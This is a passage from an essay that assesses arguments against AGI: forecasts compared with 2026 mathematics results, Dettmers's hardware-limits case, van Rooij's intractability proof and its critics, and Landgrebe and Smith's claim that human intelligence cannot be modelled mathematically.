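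Mathematics offers the clearest comparison between forecasts and results. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard problems, and those in its first three tiers resemble ones that might take a doctoral student several days. According to Murphy and colleagues, the median expert in 2025 expected AI to score 75% on these tiers by 2030. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 on the revised Tier 4, which is harder still. When that tier launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, declared Tier 4 saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish between strong models.

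Murphy and colleagues also asked experts about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000. The median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving one, or substantially helping to, by 2040, and a quarter put the chance below 30%. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven. A month earlier, OpenAI's AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof.

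These results are strong evidence against the idea that LLMs only retrieve what is in their training data, because that data can't contain a proof that nobody had found. Marcus and Russell could still argue that the systems have gaps, since a system can prove a major theorem and still misjudge a ring of stones in Go. The results have little bearing on whether a model can keep learning after its release, or on LeCun's complaint, since mathematics doesn't require knowing how physical objects behave.

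Forecasters also underestimated progress outside mathematics. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Todd compared predictions with eighteen months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies were the only group that had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly. The boldest forecasts from outside the companies were also too optimistic. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario has AGI arriving in 2027, judged in February 2026 that progress had run at about two-thirds of the pace they had expected. They moved the likely date to between 2029 and 2032.

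Whether this record refutes the 76% depends on what counts as scaling. Todd attributes the progress to larger initial training runs, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), more computing time per question, and better software around the model. All four existed in some form when the AAAI respondents answered, so one could count the progress as a success for current approaches, or equally say that it took much more than making LLMs bigger. The survey's wording is not precise enough to settle which reading is right.

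### Where nobody can check the answer

In most of these successes, a computer can check the result, such as whether a proof is valid or a program runs. Developers can use these checks to test a model and also to train it, by having it attempt millions of problems and reinforcing whatever worked. Nobody can do this for a business strategy or a research plan, whose merits may take years to emerge.

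In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, who believe that no mathematical model can capture human intelligence, go further and doubt that we can learn much about the open-ended world from any benchmark score.

Tests of research judgement provide some direct evidence of this gap. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' verdict 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human judges and 50% for guessing. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models. Two of them scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

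With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so the test can't show whether the newer models were worse than the old one or the difference was due to chance. The 77% standard is also not very high, since it means that human judges disagree with the verdict on almost one pair in four. But models that help to settle century-old problems in mathematics ought to do better than chance here if their abilities were general. Judging proposals was also the one part of the test where a larger model might have been expected to improve, and there is no sign that one did.

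AI has a similar weakness in long projects. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a 2025 comparison in which the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours for a research task. With 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. Those agents are now old, and METR's measurements suggest that newer ones can work productively for much longer. The same paper lists the areas where people still had an advantage in July 2026: staying coherent and reliable over long tasks, dealing with real novelty, knowing the limits of their own competence, learning from few examples and acting physically in the world. It adds that this advantage has been shrinking from one benchmark to the next.

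If open-ended judgement needs feedback that nobody can automate, AI could progress much more slowly in work that depends on it than in mathematics. But people face the same shortage of feedback. A scientist may complete only a few dozen projects in a career and still develop good judgement about which ones are worth starting. So the shortage alone can't make such judgement impossible to learn. The harder question is why people need so few examples, which is close to what Chollet was asking in 2019. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly.

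## Would AGI need more computing than can be supplied?

AGI could be possible in principle but need more computing than people can ever supply. Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, makes a version of this argument based on the physics of chips. Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University, and five co-authors base theirs on a theorem about learning. Neither argument depends on the faults of a particular model, so both could in theory support the claim that AGI will never arrive, which most criticisms of LLMs cannot.

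### AGI that can sew

Dettmers is best known for compressing large models so that they run on modest hardware. In his December 2025 essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, he defines AGI as a system that can do everything people can, including physical work, so a model that did every desk job but no physical work would not qualify. He complains that people in the San Francisco Bay Area leave physical tasks out of their definitions and ignore the resources AGI would consume.

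His case against robots is mostly economic. He thinks they improve with data much as LLMs do, but that data about the physical world costs too much to collect. Factories already have specialised machines that are faster and more precise than any general-purpose robot. He says most of the remaining tasks, such as stitching sleeves to a T-shirt, are not worth automating. That is a surprising claim about sewing, which employs tens of millions of people. It also depends on the price of robots, since one that is a waste of money at $50,000 might sell very well at $2,000.

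### The price of moving a number

The rest of the essay is about computing, and would also apply to a definition of AGI that didn't include robots. To calculate anything, a chip has to fetch numbers from memory, combine them and store the result. With smaller transistors, combining numbers takes very little time and energy, but the chip still has to move them to and from memory. Dettmers gives the example of caches, the small stores of data on a processor. All three levels use the same technology, but the larger ones are slower because their data is physically further from the circuits that do the arithmetic.

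The energy figures in John Hennessy's January 2026 talk, *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, support him. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes 1.1 picojoules. Reading from the nearest cache takes 10, reading from the furthest takes 100, and reading from memory outside the chip takes 1,300 to 2,600.

Programmers can reduce the amount of data a chip has to move by using each number many times once it has arrived. AI training consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers. Multiplying two 4,000-by-4,000 tables takes 64 billion multiplications but only 32 million inputs, so each input is used in 4,000 multiplications. If the chip doesn't have room to keep all the inputs close by, it has to fetch some of them again. Moving data therefore limits speed, but how much depends on the program.

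Dettmers believes that the transformer, the network design behind LLMs, is already close to the physical optimum because it combines nearby information and gathers distant information in about the simplest way possible. He may be right, but this is an expert's judgement, and he doesn't derive a minimum amount of computing that every other design would need.

### One or two more years

He then argues that steady progress needs exponentially growing resources. If each step up in ability takes ten times as much computing as the one before, four steps up take 10,000 times as much. Developers could sustain this as long as chips improved exponentially too, because a step that needs ten times the computing costs no more if computing has become ten times cheaper. He thinks new ideas won't reduce the need for computing much, since most ideas in a mature field only refine earlier ones.

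According to Dettmers, graphics processors (GPUs) stopped improving in performance per cost around 2018. Since then, manufacturers have relied on one-time improvements, such as circuits for multiplying matrices, faster memory, and shorter numbers. Going from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers roughly doubles a chip's theoretical speed, and 4-bit numbers double it again, but there is little left to cut after that. He expects gains from better connections between racks of chips to run out in 2026 or 2027, which leaves "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling".

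Lockwood (2026), who helped run a massive training job at Microsoft, describes diminishing returns in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*. Lockwood writes that Microsoft and OpenAI built an enormous supercomputer to train GPT-4's successor and that the resulting model "wasn't very good". OpenAI evidently did not give up on large clusters, since it released Astra, its first model trained on more than 100,000 GPUs, four months after the essay.

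### Where the other four-fifths go

Dan Fu, who teaches at the University of California, San Diego, and leads work on low-level chip software at Together AI, replied to Dettmers within a week in an essay called *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. According to the summary in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), large training runs such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 use only about 20% of their chips' theoretical computing capacity. When a finished model answers users, the share is often below 10%.

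We can check the 20% for Llama 4. The forum writer Vladimir Nesov quotes Meta's announcement that it trained the largest version, Behemoth, on 32,000 GPUs, each performing 390 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers. Nvidia rates that GPU, the H100, at about 1,980 trillion, so the GPUs ran at about 20% of their rated speed. Nesov estimates the whole run at 5 × 10^25 operations, which would take about 46 days at the actual speed and nine days at the rated speed.

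But more than half of the unused capacity comes from the switch to 8-bit numbers. With 16-bit numbers, the H100's rated speed is about 990 trillion operations per second, and 390 trillion would be 39% of that. Meta had trained Llama 3 at roughly the same speed per GPU using 16-bit numbers, so doubling the theoretical speed seems to have gained Meta very little. This fits both Dettmers's complaint that manufacturers advertise arithmetic speeds that memory can't keep up with and Fu's diagnosis that the software did not yet make full use of the chip.

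Fu adds that developers can train with 4-bit numbers, and that models lag behind hardware. Developers trained the models of 2025 on older chips, before clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest GPUs had made any difference. Dylan Patel, who heads the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, is even more optimistic. He suggests in Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis* that designing models, software and chips together could bring a hundredfold gain.

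Scaling would use up even these large gains within a few years. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* estimates that AI companies' computing power grows about threefold a year. At that pace, the fivefold gain from perfect use of the hardware equals about a year and a half of growth. Adding 4-bit numbers raises the gain to tenfold, or two years of growth, and Patel's hundredfold gain equals a little over four years. Fu's headroom is itself a one-time improvement, because no chip can run at more than 100% of its capacity. If Dettmers is right about exponential costs, Fu has shown only that scaling will reach its limit several years later.

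### Chips and data centres in 2026

The claim that GPUs stopped improving around 2018 looks too strong. Performance per inflation-adjusted dollar has been growing about 1.4 times a year in 32-bit arithmetic, a measure that leaves out the gains from using shorter numbers. That trend includes years before 2018, so it could hide a recent slowdown, but newer chips don't suggest a complete stop. Nvidia rates its Rubin generation, announced for 2026, at about 17 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second per package, more than three times the rating of the previous generation's GB200. Both ratings are for 8-bit numbers, so shorter numbers can't explain the difference.

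Dettmers also predicted that further gains would increasingly be trade-offs, and Nvidia's GB300 is some evidence for this. It is 1.5 times as fast as the GB200 with 4-bit numbers, probably because Nvidia gave up some of the circuitry for other kinds of arithmetic.

Chip prices could keep falling even after the designs stop improving. Nvidia's very large profit margins leave room for price cuts, and manufacturers usually learn to make a stable product more cheaply.

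This kind of chip probably has a limit. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* forecasts that the performance of GPUs built from today's type of transistor will level off between 2027 and 2035, because nobody can shrink a transistor below roughly the size of a silicon atom. It puts the ceiling between 10^14 and 10^15 32-bit operations per second, or 1.5 to 15 times the speed of an H100. The forecast relies on data from GPUs released up to 2021 and doesn't cover other kinds of hardware. If the forecast is right, GPUs will stop improving, as Dettmers claimed, though not on the date he gave.

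Companies can also buy more chips. In October 2026, SemiAnalysis expected them to add 50 gigawatts of data centres in 2027, with 60 gigawatts already under construction. A month later it described 2028 as less secure, mainly because of a freeze on permits in Texas. In an older analysis, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, Epoch AI also said the outcome depends on whether developers will spend hundreds of billions of dollars. So scaling seems likely to last through the two years that Dettmers gave it, and after that it depends on money and politics as much as on physics.

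*Slowdown After 2028* estimates the effect of a funding shortfall. Without a transformative commercial success, training compute would grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. Progress that would have taken about six years at the earlier pace would then take 20 to 25. According to the paper, AI might need decades to reach the crucial thresholds, but a delay of that length is no reason to conclude that AGI will never arrive.

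### How far away is AGI, in computing?

If the computing needed grows exponentially with each step, progress must eventually stop, but it could reach AGI first. In the example above, enough computing could be supplied if AGI were one step away, but not if it were ten. The argument therefore depends on how much more computing AGI requires, which Dettmers doesn't estimate.

He also gives evidence against a close link between ability and scale. He writes that Moonshot AI and Z.ai, two small Chinese companies, got close to the best models with far fewer resources, and that such companies might produce the best model if they "innovate beyond scale". If they can, progress can continue after scaling ends. He would presumably answer that their ideas will also run into diminishing returns, but this is the least supported step in the essay. His main example, the history of physics, shows that a field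 can get harder, but not that AI has reached that point.

The brain achieves general intelligence on about 20 watts. In an earlier forum comment, Dettmers argued that silicon can never match it. He wrote that the brain packs computation many orders of magnitude more densely than any classical computer people will be able to design, and that a chip that dense would overheat even if somebody could manufacture it.

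Suppose silicon needs a million times as much energy as the brain for the same work. A one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million brains, so it could do the work of 50. The real number could be much lower, because spreading that work across a building means moving data over long distances, which Dettmers says takes a lot of resources. But even a correct estimate of the computing needed to imitate a brain would only be an upper limit on what AGI needs, because a machine might find a way to do the same tasks with less computing. To show that AGI will never arrive, Dettmers needs a lower limit that applies to every possible design.

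He concludes that "AGI, as commonly conceived, will not happen", which is a narrower claim than his title. At most, the argument about chips supports the claim that AGI will not come from scaling, and the argument about robots supports the claim that nobody will find it worth paying for. He does not dismiss the technology. A month after publishing the essay, he disclosed that an AI model had produced more than 95% of its text from his dictated thoughts. In their debate on The MAD Podcast, *The End of GPU Scaling* (2026), he and Fu largely agreed that what matters is how useful AI becomes.

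### Dr. Ingenia's task

In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues say they have formally proved that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable. If their proof is right, better chips would not help. They accept that human cognition may be a form of computation, but they reject the inference that people can therefore build it, and soon. They describe any systems built in the short run as "at best decoys".

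The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who tries to create such a system by machine learning under highly idealised conditions. The argument is that if the task is intractable even for Ingenia, it must be at least as hard for real engineers.

Ingenia can draw examples from a distribution *D*, which is a rule for how likely each example is to come up. Every example pairs a situation *s* with something a person did in it. Ingenia also receives a number *K* and has to find a program *A* whose description is no longer than *K*. The program has to satisfy this condition:

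Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

Here *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, *B*ₛ is the set of behaviours that are human-like in situation *s*, and *n* is the length of the situation's description. The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction on the right is the probability that a behaviour chosen at random would be human-like, and ε(*n*) is the margin by which the left side must exceed that fraction.

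The standard for success is very low. If ten of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, random choice succeeds 1% of the time, and a program only has to beat that by a small margin. The margin may shrink as situations get longer, provided it shrinks no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as 1/*n*². With *n* = 100, that is 0.01%, so a program that behaves like a person 1.01% of the time would pass. Ingenia doesn't have to find such a program reliably either, because the probability of finding one, δ(*n*), may be as small as the margin.

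Ingenia can't record what people do in every situation. If *n* yes-or-no facts describe a situation, there are 2^*n* possible situations. With 300 facts, that is about 2 × 10^90, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Any method therefore has to find a general pattern in a tiny sample. Van Rooij and colleagues claim that no method can do this tractably, which usually means in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*.

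### Perfect or no better than a coin

The proof links Ingenia's task to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, in which the examples are strings of *n* zeros and ones, each labeled 0 or 1. The problem is to determine whether some efficient program of at most a given size predicts the label perfectly, or whether no program of that size does noticeably better than flipping a coin. One of the two is guaranteed to be true.

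Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this kind of problem is NP-hard. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, such as a completed sudoku, and an NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP. Nobody has proved that NP contains any problem that computers can't solve quickly, so showing that an NP-hard problem can't be solved quickly requires a further assumption. Because Hirahara's proof uses random choices, the assumption is that no fast algorithm can solve every problem in NP, even by making random choices. This assumption, written NP ⊄ BPP, implies the better-known conjecture that P ≠ NP, where P is the class of problems that computers can solve quickly.

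Suppose Ingenia has a fast method that works on any examples. Ingenia could give it the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours". A random choice is right half the time, so the method has to return a program that is right slightly more often. Ingenia could run the method repeatedly and test each program on fresh examples. If one reliably beats chance, the labels follow a pattern, and if none does after enough attempts, they almost certainly don't. Ingenia would then have a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance and, through it, to every problem in NP. If no such solution exists, Ingenia's method can't exist either.

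### The same proof for photographs

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, accepts that this works for a method that can learn from any examples. But Ingenia only needs a method that learns human behaviour, and the zeros and ones in Perfect-vs-Chance need not resemble anything people do. *D* stands for the distribution of human behaviour in the informal argument, but for almost any distribution in the proof. The proof shows only that no fast method can learn every pattern, which computer scientists have accepted since the 1980s.

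Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, compares this with SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of logical conditions can all be true together. SAT is NP-hard, yet a computer can solve it quickly if no condition involves more than two variables. Showing that a particular list is hard therefore requires an argument about that list.

He also shows that the same argument would rule out learning that is known to be possible. Every step still holds if "human behaviour" is replaced with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs, yet neural networks learned to classify those photographs in 2012. The argument would even apply to learning whether a grey image is brighter or darker than average. A grey image of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades has more than 10^24,000 possible versions, but a learner that happened to consider average brightness could pick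 up the rule from a handful of them. A huge number of possible situations makes it impossible to memorise them all, but it doesn't make learning hard if the pattern is simple.

Human behaviour is more complex than brightness, but it has structure. A person's chess moves follow the rules of chess, for example, and what people see follows the regularities of natural images. A learning method can exploit such structure if it already favours the right kind of pattern, a tendency researchers call inductive bias. The networks that succeeded on ImageNet had a design that suits photographs. Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch site on language studies, described van Rooij's result more carefully than the paper's abstract did, saying that learning a model of human cognition is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models", and an inductive bias is one such assumption.

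Van Rooij has stressed that the proof allows only distributions from which a computer can generate examples quickly. Guerzhoy answers that this restriction excludes far too little. It still allows data scrambled by a cryptographic hash function, which a computer can run quickly but which is designed so that nobody can work backwards from the output. There is no evidence that ordinary human behaviour contains patterns of that sort. Members of van Rooij's team have continued to cite the theorem as established.

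A possible defence of the proof is that people can follow any algorithm, including a hash function, so human behaviour must contain the hard patterns. Guerzhoy doubts that anyone can follow such algorithms in their head, because working memory is too small. People use pen and paper, and a learner who can see the intermediate steps has a much easier task. If the steps are hidden, the task may be impossible, but not in a way that matters for general intelligence. No machine can learn to predict messages that a person encrypts with a secret random key, but no other person can either, and it would be strange to say that people therefore lack general intelligence.

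LLMs create another difficulty for the theorem. They choose among tens of thousands of possible tokens and predict the next one in human writing far more often than a random choice would, which looks a lot like passing Ingenia's test for one kind of behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that writing is only a small part of what people do, and that the theorem is about what happens as situations grow without limit. Both points are fair, but the second means that the theorem gives no number for situations of the length that people deal with.

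Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable. Learning it could still turn out to be intractable, and researchers may never find the right inductive bias, but the theorem gives no reason to think this is likely.

Even a repaired proof would leave some routes to AGI open, because it would cover only systems that learn to behave like people from examples of people's behaviour. It would not apply to a machine that did every job well but in a thoroughly unhuman way, and such a machine would count as AGI under most definitions, including those in the surveys. Evolution also produced human cognition without solving Ingenia's problem, since it had no existing pattern to match and could keep whatever worked. Engineers who only want a capable machine are, to some extent, in the same position.

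### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Arguments like this one depend on unproven assumptions about which problems are hard, and one such assumption failed in October 2026. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the number of steps needed to solve 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which each condition involves three variables, grows exponentially with the number of variables, whatever method is used. Trying every combination of *n* variables takes up to 2^*n* attempts, and although better methods had greatly reduced the work, it still grew exponentially. On October 26, OpenAI released a proof, found by its AI, that a method exists for which the number of steps grows slower than exponentially. Anthropic also published a proof, based on an algorithm that an internal Claude model had found ten days before OpenAI's release. Lance Fortnow reported that researchers posted simpler proofs within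 days.

This does not affect the intractability theorem, which assumes NP ⊄ BPP rather than the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The new method takes fewer than exponentially many steps, but the number of steps can still grow faster than any fixed power of *n*. Whether P equals NP remains an open question.

Researchers have lost a common way of stating how hard the hard problems are. Before October, they could combine an NP-hardness proof with the hypothesis and conclude that the number of steps grows almost exponentially in *n* or in some power of it. Now they can safely conclude only that it grows faster than any fixed power of *n*, which includes very different growth rates. One example is *n*^(log₂ *n*). For *n* = 100, this formula gives about 20 trillion steps, which a computer performing 10^18 steps a second would finish in a tiny fraction of a second. The same computer would need about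 40,000 years for 2^100 steps. For *n* = 1,000, though, even the slower-growing formula gives about 8 × 10^29 steps, which would take roughly 25,000 years. A problem that is "intractable" in the technical sense can therefore take anywhere from a fraction of a second to many thousands of years, depending on the formula and the size of the problem.

The refutation also disproved a stronger version of the hypothesis, which theorists had used to argue that a transformer can't do its attention step much faster than it does now. In that step the model compares each token with every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the work. The argument has lost its support, whether or not anyone has found a faster way. This removes one mathematical reason to agree with Dettmers that the transformer is nearly optimal, though he based that belief on hardware rather than on this theory.

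Many computer scientists had believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so its failure is a reason to be a little less confident in other unproven assumptions about hardness, including NP ⊄ BPP. If P turned out to equal NP, that assumption would be false and the theorem would not apply. A computer could then find a short, efficient program that fits a set of examples, and the number of steps in the search would grow only as a fixed power of the examples' size, which is close to what Ingenia wanted. Guerzhoy's objection still stands if P does not equal NP, because somebody would still have to show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases.

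## Can human intelligence be modelled mathematically?

No amount of computing power will produce AGI if nobody can work out what the computer should run. Jobst Landgrebe, who founded the German AI company Cognotekt, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, believe that nobody ever will. *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025), the second edition of a book from 2022, argues that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons. They restated the argument in October 2026 in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026). In outline, it runs as follows:

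1. A computer can only run mathematical models.
2. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
3. Complex systems are non-ergodic, which means roughly that their past is not a fair sample of their future.
4. Nobody can obtain an adequate mathematical model of such a system.
5. Therefore no computer can reproduce the behaviour that such a system generates, including general intelligence.

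A clock is complicated but not complex in this sense. Equations predict what it will do, so Landgrebe and Smith call it a "logic system". In a complex system, such as the weather, an economy or a living body, the parts and their interactions keep changing, energy flows in from outside, and tiny differences can grow into large ones. *Why machines do not understand* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2023) says that a computer can at best partially emulate the mind, as a forecast partially emulates the weather.

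They are strict materialists about the mind, and claim only that people cannot obtain the models a computer would need.

### A good bet that ruins almost everyone

A process is ergodic if the average over one long history equals the average over all possible histories. Rolling a die is ergodic, because one person who rolls it a million times gets about the same average as a million people who roll it once.

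Landgrebe and Smith illustrate the opposite with a gamble from Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's whole wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average of the two factors is 1.05, so the average wealth of all players grows by 5% a round. But a single player who keeps going will win about half the time, and one win and one loss together multiply their wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, which is a loss of about 5% per round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949).

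The two averages soon move far apart. If every player starts with $100, average wealth after 100 rounds is about $13,000, but a player with 50 wins and 50 losses ends with 52 cents. Only about one player in seven finishes ahead. As *Cooperation in a non-Ergodic World on a Network* (2024) explains, a few players with enormous winnings account for the rising average.

### From the gamble to machine learning

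Developers train a model to make few errors on past data and hope it will make few errors on future data. Statistical theory supports this hope if both come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that a non-ergodic process breaks this condition because it keeps causing distribution shift, the mismatch between past and new data that Marcus also complains about. They think that human behaviour is always non-ergodic and that nobody can therefore ever collect an adequate sample of it.

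In a sympathetic review of the book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Saba (2022) gives the example of self-driving cars. Once there are many of them, they change the traffic, so their training data no longer describes it.

Such shifts do cause failures, but Landgrebe and Smith's conclusion is much stronger than their premise. They say that good results in training provide "no guarantee as to future performance", but that doesn't mean a system is certain to fail. Human drivers have no guarantee either, and William Rapaport, Landgrebe and Smith's colleague at Buffalo, points out in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023) that a self-driving car doesn't have to be perfectly safe to be as safe as a person.

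The gamble also has no distribution shift. The coin and the two factors stay the same in every round, so someone who has watched a few hundred tosses knows all there is to know about the next one. The game is simple enough that we can work out mathematically how to win it. A player who is allowed to stake only a quarter of their wealth gains 12.5% or loses 10% each round. A win and a loss together multiply their wealth by 1.125 × 0.9 = 1.0125, so it grows by about 0.6% a round.

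Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the gamble "does not generalise to real complex systems". But if mathematics can fully describe the gamble, which is non-ergodic, then being non-ergodic is not enough to put a process beyond mathematics. If complex systems are beyond mathematics, it must be because of some other property.

Non-ergodicity does cause trouble for standard methods. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a widely used learning algorithm chose its own stake in this game. It still lost money, because such algorithms are designed to maximise the average over all histories. The paper also reviews three ways to optimise a single history instead. One, the subject of *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (2023), transforms the rewards so that the average over time in a single history equals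 the average over all histories. In the gamble, taking the logarithm of wealth achieves this, because each toss then adds or subtracts a fixed amount however rich the player is.

### Learning which coin it is

Some non-ergodic processes are also easy to learn. Suppose somebody secretly picks one of two coins and tosses it forever. One coin lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. This process is non-ergodic by Landgrebe and Smith's definition, because the share of heads in any single history is 90% or 10%, while the average over all histories is 50%. Yet an observer who sees nine heads in the first ten tosses can be practically certain which coin it is, with odds of 43 million to one.

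*Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) sets out a far more general result for a predictor that considers every probability rule a computer could follow and gives increasing weight to those that have predicted well so far. If one of these rules generates the data, the predictor's forecasts will almost surely converge on the true probabilities, even if the process isn't ergodic.

However, no computer can run this ideal predictor. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed why in 1963. For any predictor that a computer can run, a computer can also generate a sequence of zeros and ones that the predictor will never learn. It does this by always choosing a next digit to which the predictor assigned a probability of at most 50%. So no machine can learn every computable pattern. Nobody has shown that people can either, and an AGI would need to learn only the kinds of pattern that people can learn.

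The result also assumes that the data comes from a computable process. Sterkenburg considers it hard to judge whether everything in nature comes from such a process, and Landgrebe and Smith would presumably deny that it does.

Researchers have tried to bring real neural networks closer to the ideal by training them on the output of many different computer programs. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) reports that this can teach networks very general prediction strategies. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) uses a similar idea to explain in-context learning, an LLM's ability to pick up a new task from examples in its input. On this account, the network learns how to adapt to new patterns as well as storing old ones. How far this works outside the laboratory is an open question, but it weakens the assumption that a model can only repeat what it was trained on.

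### Any function, any physical system

Landgrebe and Smith answer two theoretical objections. The first is that if intelligent behaviour is a function from what people perceive to what they do, some neural network can produce it. This objection relies on the universal approximation theorem, by which a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as one likes.

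They reply that the theorem shows only that such a network exists, not that training would find it. The theorem also covers fixed functions on bounded ranges, whereas people keep encountering new kinds of situations. And it assumes there is a stable function to approximate, which they doubt.

The first reply is correct, so the theorem can't be used to prove that AGI is possible. The doubt about stability is less convincing, because a fixed rule can produce behaviour that never stops changing. For example, a person who is asked the time can always follow the rule "look at the clock and read it out", even though the right answer changes every minute. Human behaviour may not follow from any fixed rule, but its constant change isn't evidence of that.

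The other objection comes from physics. In 1985 David Deutsch proposed what is now called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, that a universal computer (he had a quantum computer in mind) can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. The brain is a finite physical system, so a computer could simulate it, and the simulation would presumably be as intelligent as the original.

Landgrebe and Smith point out that the principle is a conjecture. They add that a simulation needs the right equations and an exact starting state. For a brain, that means the quantum state of roughly 10^26 particles and everything they interact with, which nobody could measure. They also say that even a perfect simulation would reproduce only one history of one brain and would not predict an open environment.

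This last answer fails because a person is also only one history of one brain. A perfect simulation of a good accountant, given the same letters and phone calls, would do the accounts just as well without needing to predict the economy.

The point about the starting state is a good reason to think that nobody will ever copy a brain particle by particle, but it changes the kind of impossibility they are defending. In 2022 they wrote that a solution was unavailable "for a priori reasons of mathematics", not because of any shortcomings in data, hardware, software or human brains (quoted in Hawley 2022, *WHiP-The Philosophers*). Being unable to measure 10^26 particles is a shortcoming in the data. In their 2026 paper, they accept that a brain may be simulable in principle and say that the models are unobtainable in practice. They still conclude, as they did in the book, that no machine will ever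 achieve AGI.

### Two kinds of "cannot"

Rapaport finds the same ambiguity in the fourth premise. "Nobody can model complex systems" could mean that mathematicians don't know how to do it, or that it is impossible. Landgrebe and Smith need the second meaning, and they compare their claim to Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Turing showed that assuming such a program exists leads to a contradiction. Rapaport looked for a comparable proof in the book and did not find one.

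Most of the support for the premise is instead a long survey of known methods that explains why each falls short. Such a survey can't rule out a method that nobody has thought of yet. Landgrebe and Smith answer that such a method would require a revolution in mathematics. University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022) quotes Smith as saying that the revolution would have to be more significant than the invention of calculus, and that "We are not holding our breath." The book also cites the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled out such an advance.

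Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority and notes that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus either. Saba finds most of the book convincing but also objects on this point, saying that "never" is a very long time.

Still, the premise has some evidence behind it. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), a mostly sceptical review, notes that biologists still can't model the behaviour of a roundworm with only 302 neurons, even though they have mapped every connection between them. Landgrebe and Smith say that nobody can model even a single-celled organism well enough to predict or emulate it, since more than 100,000 molecules interact inside it.

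In *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (2024), the philosopher Jonathan Simon also grants the premise for the sake of argument. He notes that mathematicians have proved some questions about changing systems to be undecidable, so at least some of the limits are matters of principle. But he doubts that an engineer would need to answer these questions. NASA can't exactly solve the equations for several bodies pulling on one another, but good approximations were enough for it to hit an asteroid seven million miles away and change its course.

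### Feathers, hurricanes and drum machines

Even if nobody can ever model a human being, it might still be possible to build a machine as capable as one. The claim that "a computer can only run mathematical models" is true if "model" means any procedure that a computer can follow, but false if it means a description of a brain. A chess program follows a mathematical procedure and beats every human player, but it is not a model of a grandmaster. The argument works only if "model" has the first meaning in its first premise and the second meaning in its fourth.

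Landgrebe and Smith's definition of AGI widens this gap. As Astral Codex Ten quotes it, a machine qualifies if it copes with the problems around us about as adequately as people do. It doesn't have to work as a brain does. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin on the same point: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." Rapaport compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who proves that no ladder can reach the moon and concludes that nobody will ever get there.

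They argue that everything must be modelled because intelligent behaviour depends on the whole system, and even a partial disturbance of the brain, such as intoxication, impairs it. But this shows only that a human brain works badly when part of it fails. A bird can't fly with a damaged wing, but aircraft designers did not have to copy the wing.

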